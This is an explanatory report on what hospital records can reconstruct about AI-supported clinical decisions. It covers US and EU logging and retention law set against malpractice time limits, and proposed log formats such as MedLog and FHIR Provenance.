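# Auditing Clinical AI Decision Support: What Physicians Can and Cannot Reconstruct from Decision Logs

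## AI decision support in hospitals and the records it leaves

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for a decision, such as an alert, a risk score or a drafted answer. In a hospital, it usually runs inside or alongside the electronic health record (EHR), the system staff use to keep patients' charts and order tests and drugs. Some of this software applies simple, fixed rules, but a growing share uses statistical or machine-learning models, and few clinicians could work out by hand why such a model produced a given result.

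People look for this software's records when a patient is harmed or someone questions a decision. Here, a decision log means all the stored records that bear on one AI-supported decision, whichever systems hold them. A reviewer normally has to assemble the log from several systems, and some of the information may never have been recorded. Computer networks have long had a common protocol, syslog, for recording events across many machines. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that medicine has no equivalent for its AI. They propose one, called MedLog, and their trials of it in working hospitals show in unusual detail what a complete log looks like.

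### The main kinds of tool

Rule-based alerts are the simplest kind of decision support. A programmer writes a condition, the EHR checks it when triggered by an event such as a physician signing an order or a timer running out, and a message appears if the condition holds. Examples include a warning about two drugs that interact and a reminder to repeat an antibiotic during a long operation. These alerts can work very well. Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, cite an institution where adherence to antibiotic redosing rose from 4.3% to 73% after it improved the tracking and alerts in its EHR. Alerts can also fire far too often, and clinicians then dismiss them by habit. An override is a clinician's recorded dismissal or rejection of an alert or recommendation. Rules are convenient to review because anyone who has the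 text of the rule and the patient's data can check whether the alert should have fired.

A risk-scoring model takes in vital signs, laboratory results and other items from the chart and returns a number, such as the probability that a patient will develop sepsis or return to hospital within a month. Software recomputes the score automatically, on a schedule or whenever new data arrive, and most runs go unnoticed.

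Image-reading software marks or ranks suspicious findings on a scan. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) gives mammogram reading as an everyday example. The input is one image, which the hospital normally archives, so it is easier to establish what the model used than for a score that draws on a constantly changing chart.

Assistants built on language models answer questions in ordinary words, summarize charts and draft documents. Many are separate from the EHR, so a physician can type a question into a website or a phone without the hospital knowing. Others work inside the chart. OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, has announced a version within the EHR of NYU Langone Health in New York that also draws on the patient's record. This difference matters when an exchange is reviewed later, because the physician supplies a stand-alone assistant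 only with the words they type, while an embedded one can add material from the chart that the physician did not type and may not have looked at.

### How widely hospitals and physicians use them

The most recent national figures for the United States come from a 2025 American Hospital Association survey. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed the data for 2,203 hospitals. About 81% used some form of AI, and 77% used generative AI, which produces text. Seventy percent used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, 55% to help interpret medical images and 41% to recommend treatments. The questionnaire listed "clinical decision support" as a separate use, which 54% reported. The paper gives overall use of predictive AI as 66% in its text and 69% in its table, so two-thirds is a reasonable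 estimate.

Richwine and colleagues compare the 77% with 32% a year earlier, which overstates the growth in generative AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the 2024 question asked only about language models integrated with the EHR. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, still nearly double the 2024 figure. All these figures count a hospital as a user if it has the tool at all, and they don't measure how often anyone acts on its output.

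Surveys of physicians come closer to daily practice. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of respondents used at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. In *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, Vaidya (2026) reports a survey by the physician network Doximity in which more than half of physicians said they used AI daily by November 2026. Doximity offers physicians its own AI tools, which is a reason for some caution about this result.

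Usage data exist for one product, OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the number of clinicians using it in a given month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. The researchers counted about 270 million queries using de-identified data from the company, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* This matters to anyone reviewing a decision, because the company has a record of what these clinicians asked and the hospitals where they work may not.

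### From patient data to the physician's note

The University Hospital of Bern runs a model called BEACON in its intensive care unit to warn early of circulatory and respiratory failure. Noori and colleagues logged it for 114 days and collected 223,840 records on 212 patients, or about a thousand runs of the model per patient. Bern is a favorable case because the team set up the logging on purpose. Suppose one of those runs ends in an alarm for circulatory failure.

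AI decision support starts with data such as bedside monitor readings and laboratory values, including lactate, which rises when the circulation fails. The chart keeps these with their times, but the model could use only what had reached the system when it ran. Point-in-time data are the patient data as they stood at that moment, without later additions or corrections. If a nurse draws blood at 6:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 7:10, a run at 7:00 cannot use it, although the chart may later show the value under 6:00. Missing data can matter as much as the recorded values. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, BEACON's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under two hours old, but 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A physician could easily take the falling score as a sign that the patient was improving.

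Each run of a model can leave an inference record, which stores the model's version, its inputs and output, and the time of the run. Without this record, the chart may contain only the final score or no sign that a model was used.

The score then triggers an alarm only if it crosses a threshold that people choose and may later change. Other settings can also affect whether physicians receive an alert. In Bern, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission, when staff were already at the bedside and little data was available, so the team decided to withhold that hour's alerts from physicians. From then on, the model could generate an alert that no physician received. A reviewer with only the inference record would wrongly conclude that physicians had received it, so the reviewer would also need the settings in force that day.

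If the alarm does go out, an alert log can record which alerts fired, who the software showed them to and how those people responded. A score that sits in a column of the patient list triggers no alert. Its display may leave only a line in the EHR audit log, which automatically records who opened, entered or changed what in the electronic health record, and when. That line shows that a physician opened the page, but not whether the physician looked at the column.

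The physician may then accept the alert, dismiss it, or leave it alone. Systems reduce these responses to a few categories, which can be crude. Noori and colleagues logged a second model, which monitored tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City. The software classed an alert as "handled" if it prompted an interaction and as "ignored" otherwise. If a doctor read the alert and went straight to the patient without touching the screen, the software would presumably have classed the alert as ignored.

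Orders are better documented. The EHR stores each one with a name and a time, so an auditor can easily find a lactate test ordered ten minutes after an alarm. Linking the test to the alarm is harder unless the physician ordered it from within the alert.

The last record on this path is the note, where the physician describes the patient and the plan. If reasons are recorded at all, they are normally in the note. The note is written after the decision, and the audit log can show when its author began and altered it. A newer complication is that the words may not be the physician's own. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analyzed, 73% of hospitals used ambient documentation, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note.

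### Where the records lie

These records belong to different systems, and hardly any of them exist for the purpose of reviewing an AI-supported decision.

| Record | Usual holder | Main reason it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Chart, with orders and notes | Hospital, in the EHR | Care, billing, compliance |
| EHR audit log | Hospital, in the EHR | Privacy and security |
| Alert log | Hospital, in the EHR or in the tool that raised the alert | Maintenance of the alerts |
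| Inference record, including a chatbot's questions and answers | Hospital, EHR developer or outside vendor | Running and improving the product |

The audit log is the most widely available of them, because nearly every American hospital has an EHR and federal privacy rules require the log. It records who opened a patient's record, what they did and when. Huilgol, Adler‐Milstein and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, explain that the log was originally meant to detect unauthorized access to charts and that researchers later used it to study how clinicians work. This history accounts for some of its weaknesses as evidence. The log can overstate the time spent on a chart if a physician leaves a session open while seeing a patient, and understate it if the physician has several windows open at once. Huilgol and colleagues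 therefore want researchers to check conclusions from the log against direct observation. EHR vendors also differ in what they track and in how much detail, according to Tewfik and colleagues. Most seriously for this subject, Noori and colleagues say that audit logs do not capture the use of AI models at all, so even a complete log of the pages a physician opened could omit what the model had computed.

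Huilgol and colleagues describe current EHRs as built for coding and structured forms more than for helping doctors reach decisions. A chart will therefore reliably contain the diagnosis codes that support a bill, but it may not contain a score that a physician looked at and disagreed with.

Inference records are the most scattered. TechTarget's *ONC issues final data brief on EHR adoption, highlights market consolidation* reports that three developers supply the EHRs of four in five American hospitals, and that one of them, Epic, supplies half. Audit logs therefore come from a handful of products, while AI tools come from many sources. Richwine and colleagues found that among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used tools from third parties, 61% used tools from their EHR developer and 29% used tools of their own. Of the hospitals that used AI to interpret images, 73% got it entirely from sources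 other than the EHR developer. In one night, a patient's care could easily involve a sepsis score from the EHR developer, chest scan software from a second company and a chatbot on the resident's phone from a third. Who stores each tool's records depends on the contract and on how the hospital installed the tool, so it is not necessarily the developer. Still, with so many suppliers, a reviewer may have to ask three or four organizations for records, and some may have no duty to keep any.

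### Who consults them, and what they ask

The treating physician is often the first to look at the records, and mostly wants to know what was on the screen at the time, before the outcome was known. A peer-review committee, made up of colleagues who judge whether care met professional standards, needs the same information to decide whether a competent doctor who had it would have acted the same way. Safety investigators care less about the individual than about whether the fault will recur, so they look for patterns across many patients, such as the burst of alarms after admission in Bern.

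Regulators usually focus on the product. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools by January 2026, Handler reports, and it has signaled looser oversight of some decision support software, which leaves more of the checking to developers and hospitals. Lawyers examine the care of a single patient. A plaintiff claiming negligence has to show a duty, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused, and records can be relevant to each. Tewfik and colleagues describe how risk managers, attorneys and expert witnesses use audit logs to establish who took part in a patient's care, and they warn that overrides leave an electronic record that can strengthen a plaintiff's case. The same records can help the defense when they show a prompt and sensible response.

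These readers are all asking one or more of three questions: what the system output, what the physician did, and why. It helps to separate them because an answer to one is poor evidence for another. An inference record with a risk of 0.9 shows what the model computed, but not whether the physician saw it. Similarly, an override record establishes only that someone clicked a button, which may or may not have been the right one.

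Even very good records are weakest at showing why clinicians acted as they did. Clinicians tested lactate within four hours in 74% of cases after a BEACON alarm for circulatory failure, against 60% in comparison periods. Noori and colleagues do not conclude that the alarms prompted the tests, because a patient who is visibly getting worse could set off the alarm and independently worry the doctor. In Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians ignored more alerts for patients with the most severe tetanus than for milder cases. They may have been tired of alerts, unsure how to read them, or already aware that the patient was very ill.

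An audit log can show that a physician completed a note late but not why, so the two sides in court can interpret the same timestamp in opposite ways. Tewfik and colleagues give the example of a physician who completes the note long after a critical incident. The defense can argue that the physician was busy looking after the patient, while the plaintiff can argue that the physician was taking time to word the note with a lawsuit in mind.

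## Which logs the law requires and how long they are kept

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a hospital to keep a complete decision log, but several require parts of one for purposes such as protecting privacy or monitoring a product after sale. The US rules mostly require records of who opened a chart. The EU's AI Act requires logs of the model's operation, but the minimum retention period is only six months, and the Act will not apply to most medical AI until August 2028.

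### HIPAA and the six-year dispute

The main American law on the privacy of health information is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Security Rule applies to hospitals, most other providers and insurers, and their "business associates", the outside companies that handle patient data for them. The duty to log comes from a single sentence, 45 CFR 164.312(b), which requires these organizations to have hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in information systems that contain or use electronic health information about identifiable patients. Another provision, 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D), requires them to review audit logs and similar records regularly.

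This wording arguably covers AI, because a sepsis model that reads a patient's laboratory values uses health information, which would make its runs "activity". But the rule lists no data fields, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has confirmed in its guidance on technical safeguards that organizations decide what to collect based on their own risk analysis. Those analyses usually focus on unauthorized access to charts. A hospital whose log shows that the model's account read a chart at 7:00 has probably complied, even if it kept no record of the model's score.

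HIPAA may not apply to a chatbot on a physician's own phone. The company that provides it is a business associate only if it handles identifiable patient data on behalf of the hospital or another covered organization.

Lawyers disagree about how long a hospital must keep its logs. Under 164.316(b), an organization must keep its security policies for six years, along with a written record of any "action, activity, or assessment" that the Security Rule requires it to document. The six years run from the date the document was created or was last in effect, whichever is later.

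The case for applying this to raw logs is that the audit-control rule requires organizations to record activity, and a log entry is a written record of activity. Patients can also ask for an account of certain disclosures of their data over the previous six years, which a hospital may struggle to give if it has deleted its logs.

The six-year requirement may not cover raw log entries, because the audit-control rule requires a mechanism and never uses the word "document", which the drafters used elsewhere, as in the duty to "document security incidents and their outcomes". On this reading, the six years cover the hospital's logging policy, the reports of its reviews and any log extracts in an incident file, but the hospital can delete the raw entries sooner. This narrower reading fits the wording better. Still, HHS has six years to bring a penalty case for a violation, which is a good reason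 for a hospital to keep its logs that long.

Both sides agree that the six-year requirement covers the retention policy itself. A reviewer who finds a gap in the logs can therefore ask for the policy in force at the time and check whether the hospital deleted the entries on schedule or lost them some other way.

### The audit log in certified health records

The rules for certified EHRs are more specific about what logs must contain. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying products. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified products for a Medicare program that affects their payments, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified EHR, according to survey data in Legal 500's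 *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

Under 45 CFR 170.315(d)(2), a certified EHR must be able to record actions on electronic health information, and the developer must ship it with logging switched on. The EHR must not be able to change, overwrite or delete log entries, and it must be able to detect tampering with them. If it allows logging to be switched off, only a small set of users may be able to do so, and the EHR must record in the log that it was off. Paragraph (d)(3) also requires the EHR to produce an audit report for any chosen period.

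Section 170.210 sets out what each log entry must contain, largely by reference to a standard from ASTM International. An entry records the date and time, the patient, the user, the type of action (such as viewing, changing or printing) and the data concerned. The section also requires the EHR to synchronize its clock with a network time service, a provision that ONC (2024) updated in its HTI-1 rule. Synchronized clocks help a reviewer determine whether a physician opened the chart before or after a result arrived. A third-party model on its own server may be outside the certified product, in which case its clock could be wrong by several minutes without violating the requirement.

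None of these fields is for a model's output. The criteria also set no retention period, because they govern what the developer's product can do, not what the hospital does with the data. A hospital could delete log entries after a year and still be using a certified EHR.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these criteria from its certification program. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the proposal, known as HTI-5, would have removed all 13 privacy and security criteria, among other cuts. The American Hospital Association objected that this could shift risk and cost from developers to hospitals. ONC kept the criteria in the final rule, published on October 28, 2026, but will consider its approach to them in future rulemaking, according to National Law Review. ONC could propose the next rule, HTI-6, before the end of 2026, according to Legal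 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

### The decision support criterion after HTI-5

In HTI-1, ONC created the one certification criterion that deals directly with decision support, 170.315(b)(11). It divides the software into two classes. "Predictive" interventions use models that learned relationships from training or example data. This definition applies whatever the tool's purpose or level of risk, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a professional society for health IT. "Evidence-based" interventions are, roughly, rule-based alerts.

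As first written, the criterion required the EHR to support "source attributes", labels describing where each tool came from. Predictive tools had 31 of them, including intended use, input features, training data and validation results. Developers also had to analyze and manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, and to review that information every year.

Under the third part, a certified EHR must let users give feedback on evidence-based interventions and let authorized staff export the data. Each exported record must contain at least the intervention, the user's action, any comment, the user, the date and the location. This is close to an alert log, and it's the nearest thing in federal law to a required record of overrides. But it has never covered predictive tools. The EHR must be able to export a physician's dismissal of a drug-interaction warning, but this criterion doesn't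 require any record when the physician dismisses an alarm from a machine-learning model.

HTI-5 removes the source attributes and the risk management duties, and keeps the feedback requirement under a new number, (b)(11)(ii)(B). This takes effect on December 28, 2026. National Law Review reports that ONC made the change because developers had told it most clinical users did not engage with the material. That reason is fair for physicians at the bedside, who have little time to read about training data, but weaker for a committee trying to establish, a year after an injury, whether the developer had tested the model on patients like the one injured. The hospital association had asked ONC to keep the criterion unchanged.

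The criterion never required a record of individual model runs, so HTI-5 did not remove one. The source attributes described the model in general. A reviewer could have learned from them that a sepsis model used lactate as an input, but not which lactate value it used for a given patient at 7:00. Reviewers lose a guaranteed place to look up that description. ONC points out that developers may leave the function in their products, and Legal 500 expects that many of the removed capabilities will depend on contracts. A hospital that wants the model's documentation should ask for it when buying or renewing the tool.

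Another deadline should bring separately certified decision support products under the audit-log rules. ONC lists December 31, 2027, as the deadline for developers to make a privacy and security update to products certified for decision support. Alabama HIMSS, a state chapter of the same society, explains that these products must then also be certified to privacy and security criteria. HTI-5 left the framework behind this requirement in place, so the requirement appears to stand. Entries in the access log will still describe users' actions and not the model's calculations.

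### What the FDA asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued in January 2026, explains when software counts as a medical device and so comes under FDA rules. By statute, software that advises health professionals can stay outside those rules if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

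This last condition applies when the physician uses the software and doesn't require anyone to keep a record. The FDA looks for things like a plain description of the software's logic and data, and the patient information behind a particular recommendation. A developer could show all of this on a screen that closes when the physician moves on. The physician would have had a proper chance to review the advice, but the hospital would have nothing to show a reviewer the next day.

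Software that fails the test is a device, and device rules require some record-keeping. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a hospital that learns a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death or serious injury must report it within ten working days and keep a file on the event for two years. The manufacturer must keep its own file for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. However, nobody will open a file unless someone suspects that the software played a part, for example by giving a low risk score that reassured the physician.

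### The chart and the images

The oldest retention rules cover the medical record itself. Medicare's conditions for hospitals (42 CFR 482.24) require them to keep medical records for at least five years, and many states require longer. Section 482.26 sets the same minimum for radiology reports and scans. A separate federal rule requires facilities to keep mammograms for five years, or ten if the patient has no further mammograms there.

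The law requires hospitals to keep scans for reasons unrelated to AI, so it also protects the input to image-reading software. The same rule covers the software's marks on a scan if the hospital files them with the report or the images, but it may not cover marks that appeared only in the vendor's viewer.

Once a hospital files a score or chatbot answer in the chart, the chart's retention period also applies to it. Filing is therefore the simplest way to keep an output for a long time, but it does not preserve the input data as it stood when the model ran.

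HHS also changed patients' rights of access in November 2026. Hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a request for records, according to National Law Review's *HHS Finalizes Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*. Patients should get their charts sooner, but the change doesn't require hospitals to create or keep any new log.

### The European Union's AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act cover logs for "high-risk" systems. An AI tool qualifies as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that most diagnostic AI tools fall into device classes that need this assessment. A general chatbot whose developer does not market it for medical purposes would normally not qualify, even if many doctors use it at work.

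Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale (by the developer), and monitoring its operation (by the organization using it). Article 19 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, usually the hospital. Each must keep its logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

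The hospital must retain only the logs "under its control," so it may have almost nothing to keep if a vendor runs the model on its own servers and sends the hospital only a score.

These articles do not clearly require a full inference record. The logs must make the system's functioning traceable. Storing each run's version, inputs and output is the obvious way to do this, but the Act does not list those items for medical AI. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data behind a match and the people who verified the result. The drafters evidently could have required inputs and human checks for medical AI too. A developer of a sepsis model could argue that logging versions, errors and alarms is enough for the three purposes. That seems a weak argument for omitting outputs, since it is hard to monitor a model without knowing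 what it produced, but a stronger one for not keeping every input. Article 12 does not require a medical system to log whether the physician agreed with it.

Article 11 of the Act requires the provider to describe the system's logic, algorithms and main design choices, as Berz explains, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep that description for ten years after the product goes on the market. A reviewer in Europe may therefore be able to find out how a model worked in general long after the log of what it did for one patient is gone.

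These duties aren't in force yet. An EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to a separate list of uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients, and the later date applies to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

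The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although the original text gave systems meant for public authorities a deadline of August 2030. The rules for medical devices could also change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act's annex where the logging articles would not apply to them directly.

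### The duties compared with the time limits for lawsuits

The table sets out the main duties. The last column shows how far each one reaches the model's own inputs and outputs.

| Duty | Who keeps the record | Required content | Minimum period | Model's inputs and outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA audit controls, 164.312(b) | Hospital and business associates | Activity in systems with patient data; no set fields | Six years or none, depending on the reading | Arguable, but hospitals can probably comply without them |
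| Certified EHR audit log, 170.315(d) and 170.210 | Hospital, using the developer's software | Time, user, patient, action, data concerned | None | No |
| Decision support feedback, 170.315(b)(11) | Hospital, using the developer's software | Intervention, action taken, comment, user, date, location | None | No; covers responses to rule-based alerts only |
| FDA event files, 21 CFR Part 803 | Hospital and manufacturer | Information on a reportable death or serious injury | Two years; sometimes longer for the manufacturer | Only if someone adds them to the file |
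| Medicare hospital records, 482.24 and 482.26 | Hospital | Chart, radiology reports and images | Five years | Images, and any output in the chart |
| AI Act logs, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), for most medical AI from August 2028 | Provider and hospital, for logs under their control | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Six months | Outputs probably; full inputs uncertain |
| AI Act technical documentation, Articles 11 and 18 | Provider | Logic, algorithms and design of the system | Ten years after marketing | No; describes the model in general |

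Patients have much longer than six months to sue. The limits vary widely, and the rules for children are often different. Two American states and two EU countries show the range.

| Place | Adult's claim | Child's claim | Hospital must keep the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2.5 years from the act or the end of continuous treatment; up to 7 years from the act for a missed cancer | Extended during childhood, up to 10 years from the act | 6 years or until age 21, whichever is later |
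| California | 3 years from injury or 1 year from discovery, whichever comes first | 3 years from the act, or until the eighth birthday for a child under six, if later | 7 years or until age 19, whichever is later |
| Germany | 3 years from the end of the year in which the patient learned of the claim, up to 30 years | The same, but the parents' knowledge counts | 10 years after treatment |
| France | 10 years from when the injury stabilized | The 10 years start at 18 | 20 years after the last stay, and at least until age 28 |

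Suppose a model in a New York hospital gives a newborn girl a low sepsis score in March 2027, and a missed infection injures her. Her family can sue until March 2037. The hospital has to keep her chart until she turns 21, in 2048. It must keep the audit log until March 2033 on the broad reading of HIPAA, but on the narrow reading it could delete the log sooner. For the last four years in which the family can sue, no federal logging rule requires the hospital to keep the record of who opened the chart, and the hospital may never have been required to keep the inference record.

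An audit log kept for six years would outlast the filing deadline for most malpractice claims by adults in New York and California. The exceptions include claims over a missed cancer in New York, where the deadline can reach seven years. This gap matters because AI has become common in mammography.

France comes closest to keeping medical records for as long as patients can sue. A person injured as a child can generally sue until at least age 28, and the hospital must keep the chart until then. But that rule covers only the medical file. Unless the hospital puts the model's output in that file, or French law treats the log as part of it, the AI Act would allow the log to be deleted after six months if that is an "appropriate" period for the tool. Six months seems hard to justify for a tool used on infants. A regulator or court could interpret "appropriate" as requiring more than the six-month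 minimum, though nobody has yet tested how much more.

A hospital can keep its logs for longer than any of these minimums. European data protection law does not let organizations keep personal data longer than necessary, but defending possible legal claims can justify keeping it. Berz argues from English case law that courts may draw an adverse inference when a party fails to preserve information within its control, so deleting logs early could hurt a hospital's defense. In England, a child injured by negligent treatment generally has until the age of 21 to sue, which can be many years after the treatment.

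When a vendor holds the records, the hospital will usually have to set the retention period by contract. The contract should also cover what happens to the logs when the contract ends, since a hospital may well change vendors several times before a newborn patient's right to sue expires.

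## What a log must contain for a recommendation to be reconstructed

A hospital cannot reconstruct a recommendation if nobody recorded the data the model used, even if it keeps its logs for ten years. The laws on logging give little detail about what a log must contain, so the most useful list of what to record comes from MedLog, a protocol proposed by Noori and colleagues. MedLog creates one record with nine fields each time software runs a model. The fields are the same for a risk score, an image reader or a chatbot.

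### The nine fields of a MedLog record

| Field | What it holds | What a reviewer could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Times of the run and of the data retrieval, server, identifiers | Did the model run before or after the laboratory result arrived? |
| Model | Name and version, with links to the model's documentation | Which version produced the score, and did it have a known fault? |
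| User | The program that called the model and, if known, the person behind it | Did a physician ask for this, or did the model run on a schedule? |
| Target | The patient's identifier | Whose score was it? |
| Inputs | Data values, or the full text given to a chatbot | Was the advice wrong because of the data or because of the model? |
| Artifacts | Retrieved documents, intermediate steps, confidence, influence of each input | Which guideline did the chatbot find before it answered? |
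| Outputs | The score, text or recommendation meant for people | What was the advice? |
| Outcomes | Later treatment and results | What happened to the patient, and to others with similar scores? |
| Feedback | Ratings, comments and responses to alerts | Did anyone reject the advice at the time? |

A hospital can fill in all nine fields correctly and still leave gaps, because some of them require less than their names suggest.

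The header records when the software retrieved the data and when it ran the model. Suppose the software retrieves a patient's data at 6:58 and runs the model at 7:00. A lactate result that arrives at 6:59 will be in the chart before the run but not among the model's inputs. A reviewer who has only the time of the run would probably conclude that the model received the result and scored the patient wrongly.

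A version number is enough for the model field if the model stays fixed between releases. But some systems keep a memory of earlier exchanges or continue learning, so two runs of the same version can differ. MedLog's artifacts field can hold a snapshot of that memory. A chatbot that searches guidelines before answering can also change without a new version when someone updates the guidelines. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose logging every such update, along with the exact guideline section and version behind each answer. Their system is only a design so far, but the requirement is sensible because a later reviewer needs to see the guideline as it read when the system answered.

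The user field only has to name the process that called the model directly. For a scheduled risk score, that is a timer. For a chatbot inside the EHR, it may be one of the hospital's servers, and the physician appears only if the hospital also records who was behind the request. Noori and colleagues want hospitals to record that person where possible, but expect this to be harder on inpatient wards, where a team looks after each patient. The field identifies whoever started the run, who may not be the person who read the result.

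The definition of the outputs field is ambiguous. Noori and colleagues define it as outputs "intended for human users", while the *MedLog API Specification* from Zitnik Lab, the Harvard lab behind the protocol, describes the matching message as content shown to a person. What is intended for users and what they are shown can differ. After BEACON, the intensive care model in Bern, raises an alarm, it raises no further alarms for a set period, which lengthens for patients who remain at high risk, so a score above the threshold with no alarm is normal. None of the nine fields is specifically for thresholds or silencing rules, although a hospital could put them in the header, which has room for the conditions of the run.

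Outcomes are the hardest field to fill, because someone has to decide which later events belong to which run. A clinician can state the connection, or an automated query can attach every event within a few hours of the run. These links differ greatly as evidence, so Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong each one is. Feedback is easier to attach but often missing, and a physician who leaves no comment may have agreed, disagreed or never seen the advice.

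Noori and colleagues allow hospitals with few resources to keep a minimal record containing only the header, model and outputs. Such a record could show, for example, that version 2 of a model produced a score of 0.9 at 7:00, but not for which patient. These records could still help a hospital count runs or notice that scores have drifted upward. To review one patient's care, someone would have to match the times and places of the runs to the hospital's patient visits.

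### How a record is assembled

MedLog builds each record from separate messages. The software sends the first message as the run starts, with the header, model, user, target and inputs, so a run that crashes still leaves a partial record. Later messages add the artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback as each becomes available, which for an outcome could be weeks later.

Suppose a sepsis model starts scoring a patient at 7:00 and its server runs out of memory two seconds later. The log will contain the first message, including the patient and the data, but no output, so a reviewer can see that scoring started but produced no result. Without that message, the reviewer couldn't tell whether scoring had crashed or never started.

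An output message could be missing even though the model ran normally and displayed its score. Noori and colleagues recommend sending messages in the background so that logging never delays an alert, and they let devices with poor connections store messages and send them later. Both are sound choices for patient care, but they allow messages to get lost. A reviewer would have to look for the score elsewhere, such as in the chart, before concluding that the run had failed.

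Each message has its own identifier and time. Two other identifiers link messages. One is the same for the whole run, and the other points to the earlier message that the new one expands on. These links matter most for chatbots, since one question can set off a search, several calls to the model and a final check, each with its own record. Zitnik Lab's specification, still at version 0.0.1, does not require either linking identifier, so a program could send a valid message about a patient's outcome that nobody can connect to a run. A hospital adopting the protocol should require at least one of these identifiers.

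The endpoints that receive the messages are write-once, so programs can add to the record but cannot replace existing entries. If a physician comments on an alert after the patient has been harmed, the comment becomes a new message with a later timestamp. Reviewers can then distinguish what people thought during the event from what they thought once they knew the result.

### Other formats for recording AI use

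Much of the health data that hospitals exchange uses a standard called Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), from the standards organization HL7. FHIR divides a patient's chart into small units called resources, such as one laboratory result or one diagnosis. Two types of resource are used to record information about the data themselves.

AuditEvent is a common format for audit log entries. A hospital could use an AuditEvent to record that a program called a model, but the format is not designed around a model's inputs and scores. Noori and colleagues suggest linking MedLog records to AuditEvents, which would let a reviewer go from the entry showing that a physician opened a page to the record of the model run that produced the score on that page.

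Provenance describes where data came from. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains how to use provenance for data that AI has produced or changed. By August 2026, HL7 had labeled the guide version 1.0.0 for trial use, although that build still carried a notice that it was not an authorized publication.

At the simpler of the guide's two levels, software adds the tag AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") to a resource or to one element in it, such as a diagnosis code in a report. The tag shows that AI was involved, but it does not identify the model or show whether a clinician checked the result. HL7 has defined further codes that add some of that context.

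The fuller level is a Provenance record, which can name the model and its maker, the prompt, the patient data supplied and any person who reviewed the output. In one of HL7's examples, an AI system interprets a laboratory result and writes a follow-up care plan, and a human verifies both. The Provenance record lists the AI system and the human, along with the patient summary, the result, the care plan definition and the prompt. Another example, HL7's *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results*, gives separate times for the AI's work (12:00) and its recording (12:05), which would help a reviewer notice a record written much later.

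HL7 strongly recommends using the tag and the Provenance record together but leaves the tag optional because it could have adverse effects in some uses. Without the tag, a reader has to check every item in the chart for a Provenance record. This takes an extra step because the link runs only from the Provenance record to the data. The blog post *ai use transparency in healthcare* (2025) explains that a reader can search for Provenance records about an item or request the two together, and that a sender can also include the Provenance record inside the item. If a hospital forwards only a tagged diagnosis, the next hospital will know that AI was involved but may not know how.

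The larger limitation is that a Provenance record must describe a piece of data. If a model's alarm leads a physician to change a diagnosis, the new diagnosis can have a Provenance record, but if the physician dismisses the alarm, or reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and writes nothing down, the chart may contain nothing for a record to describe. MedLog records the model's run whether or not the result reaches the chart, so it is better suited to cases where the physician disregarded or never received the advice.

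Logs can also omit the decisions of the people who chose and configured the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log of a model's whole life, from its training data through testing and release to later changes. The log records human decisions, including waivers of safety requirements, as separate events. When a committee approves a model for a ward, the entry records the person responsible, the reasons, the permitted uses and any conditions.

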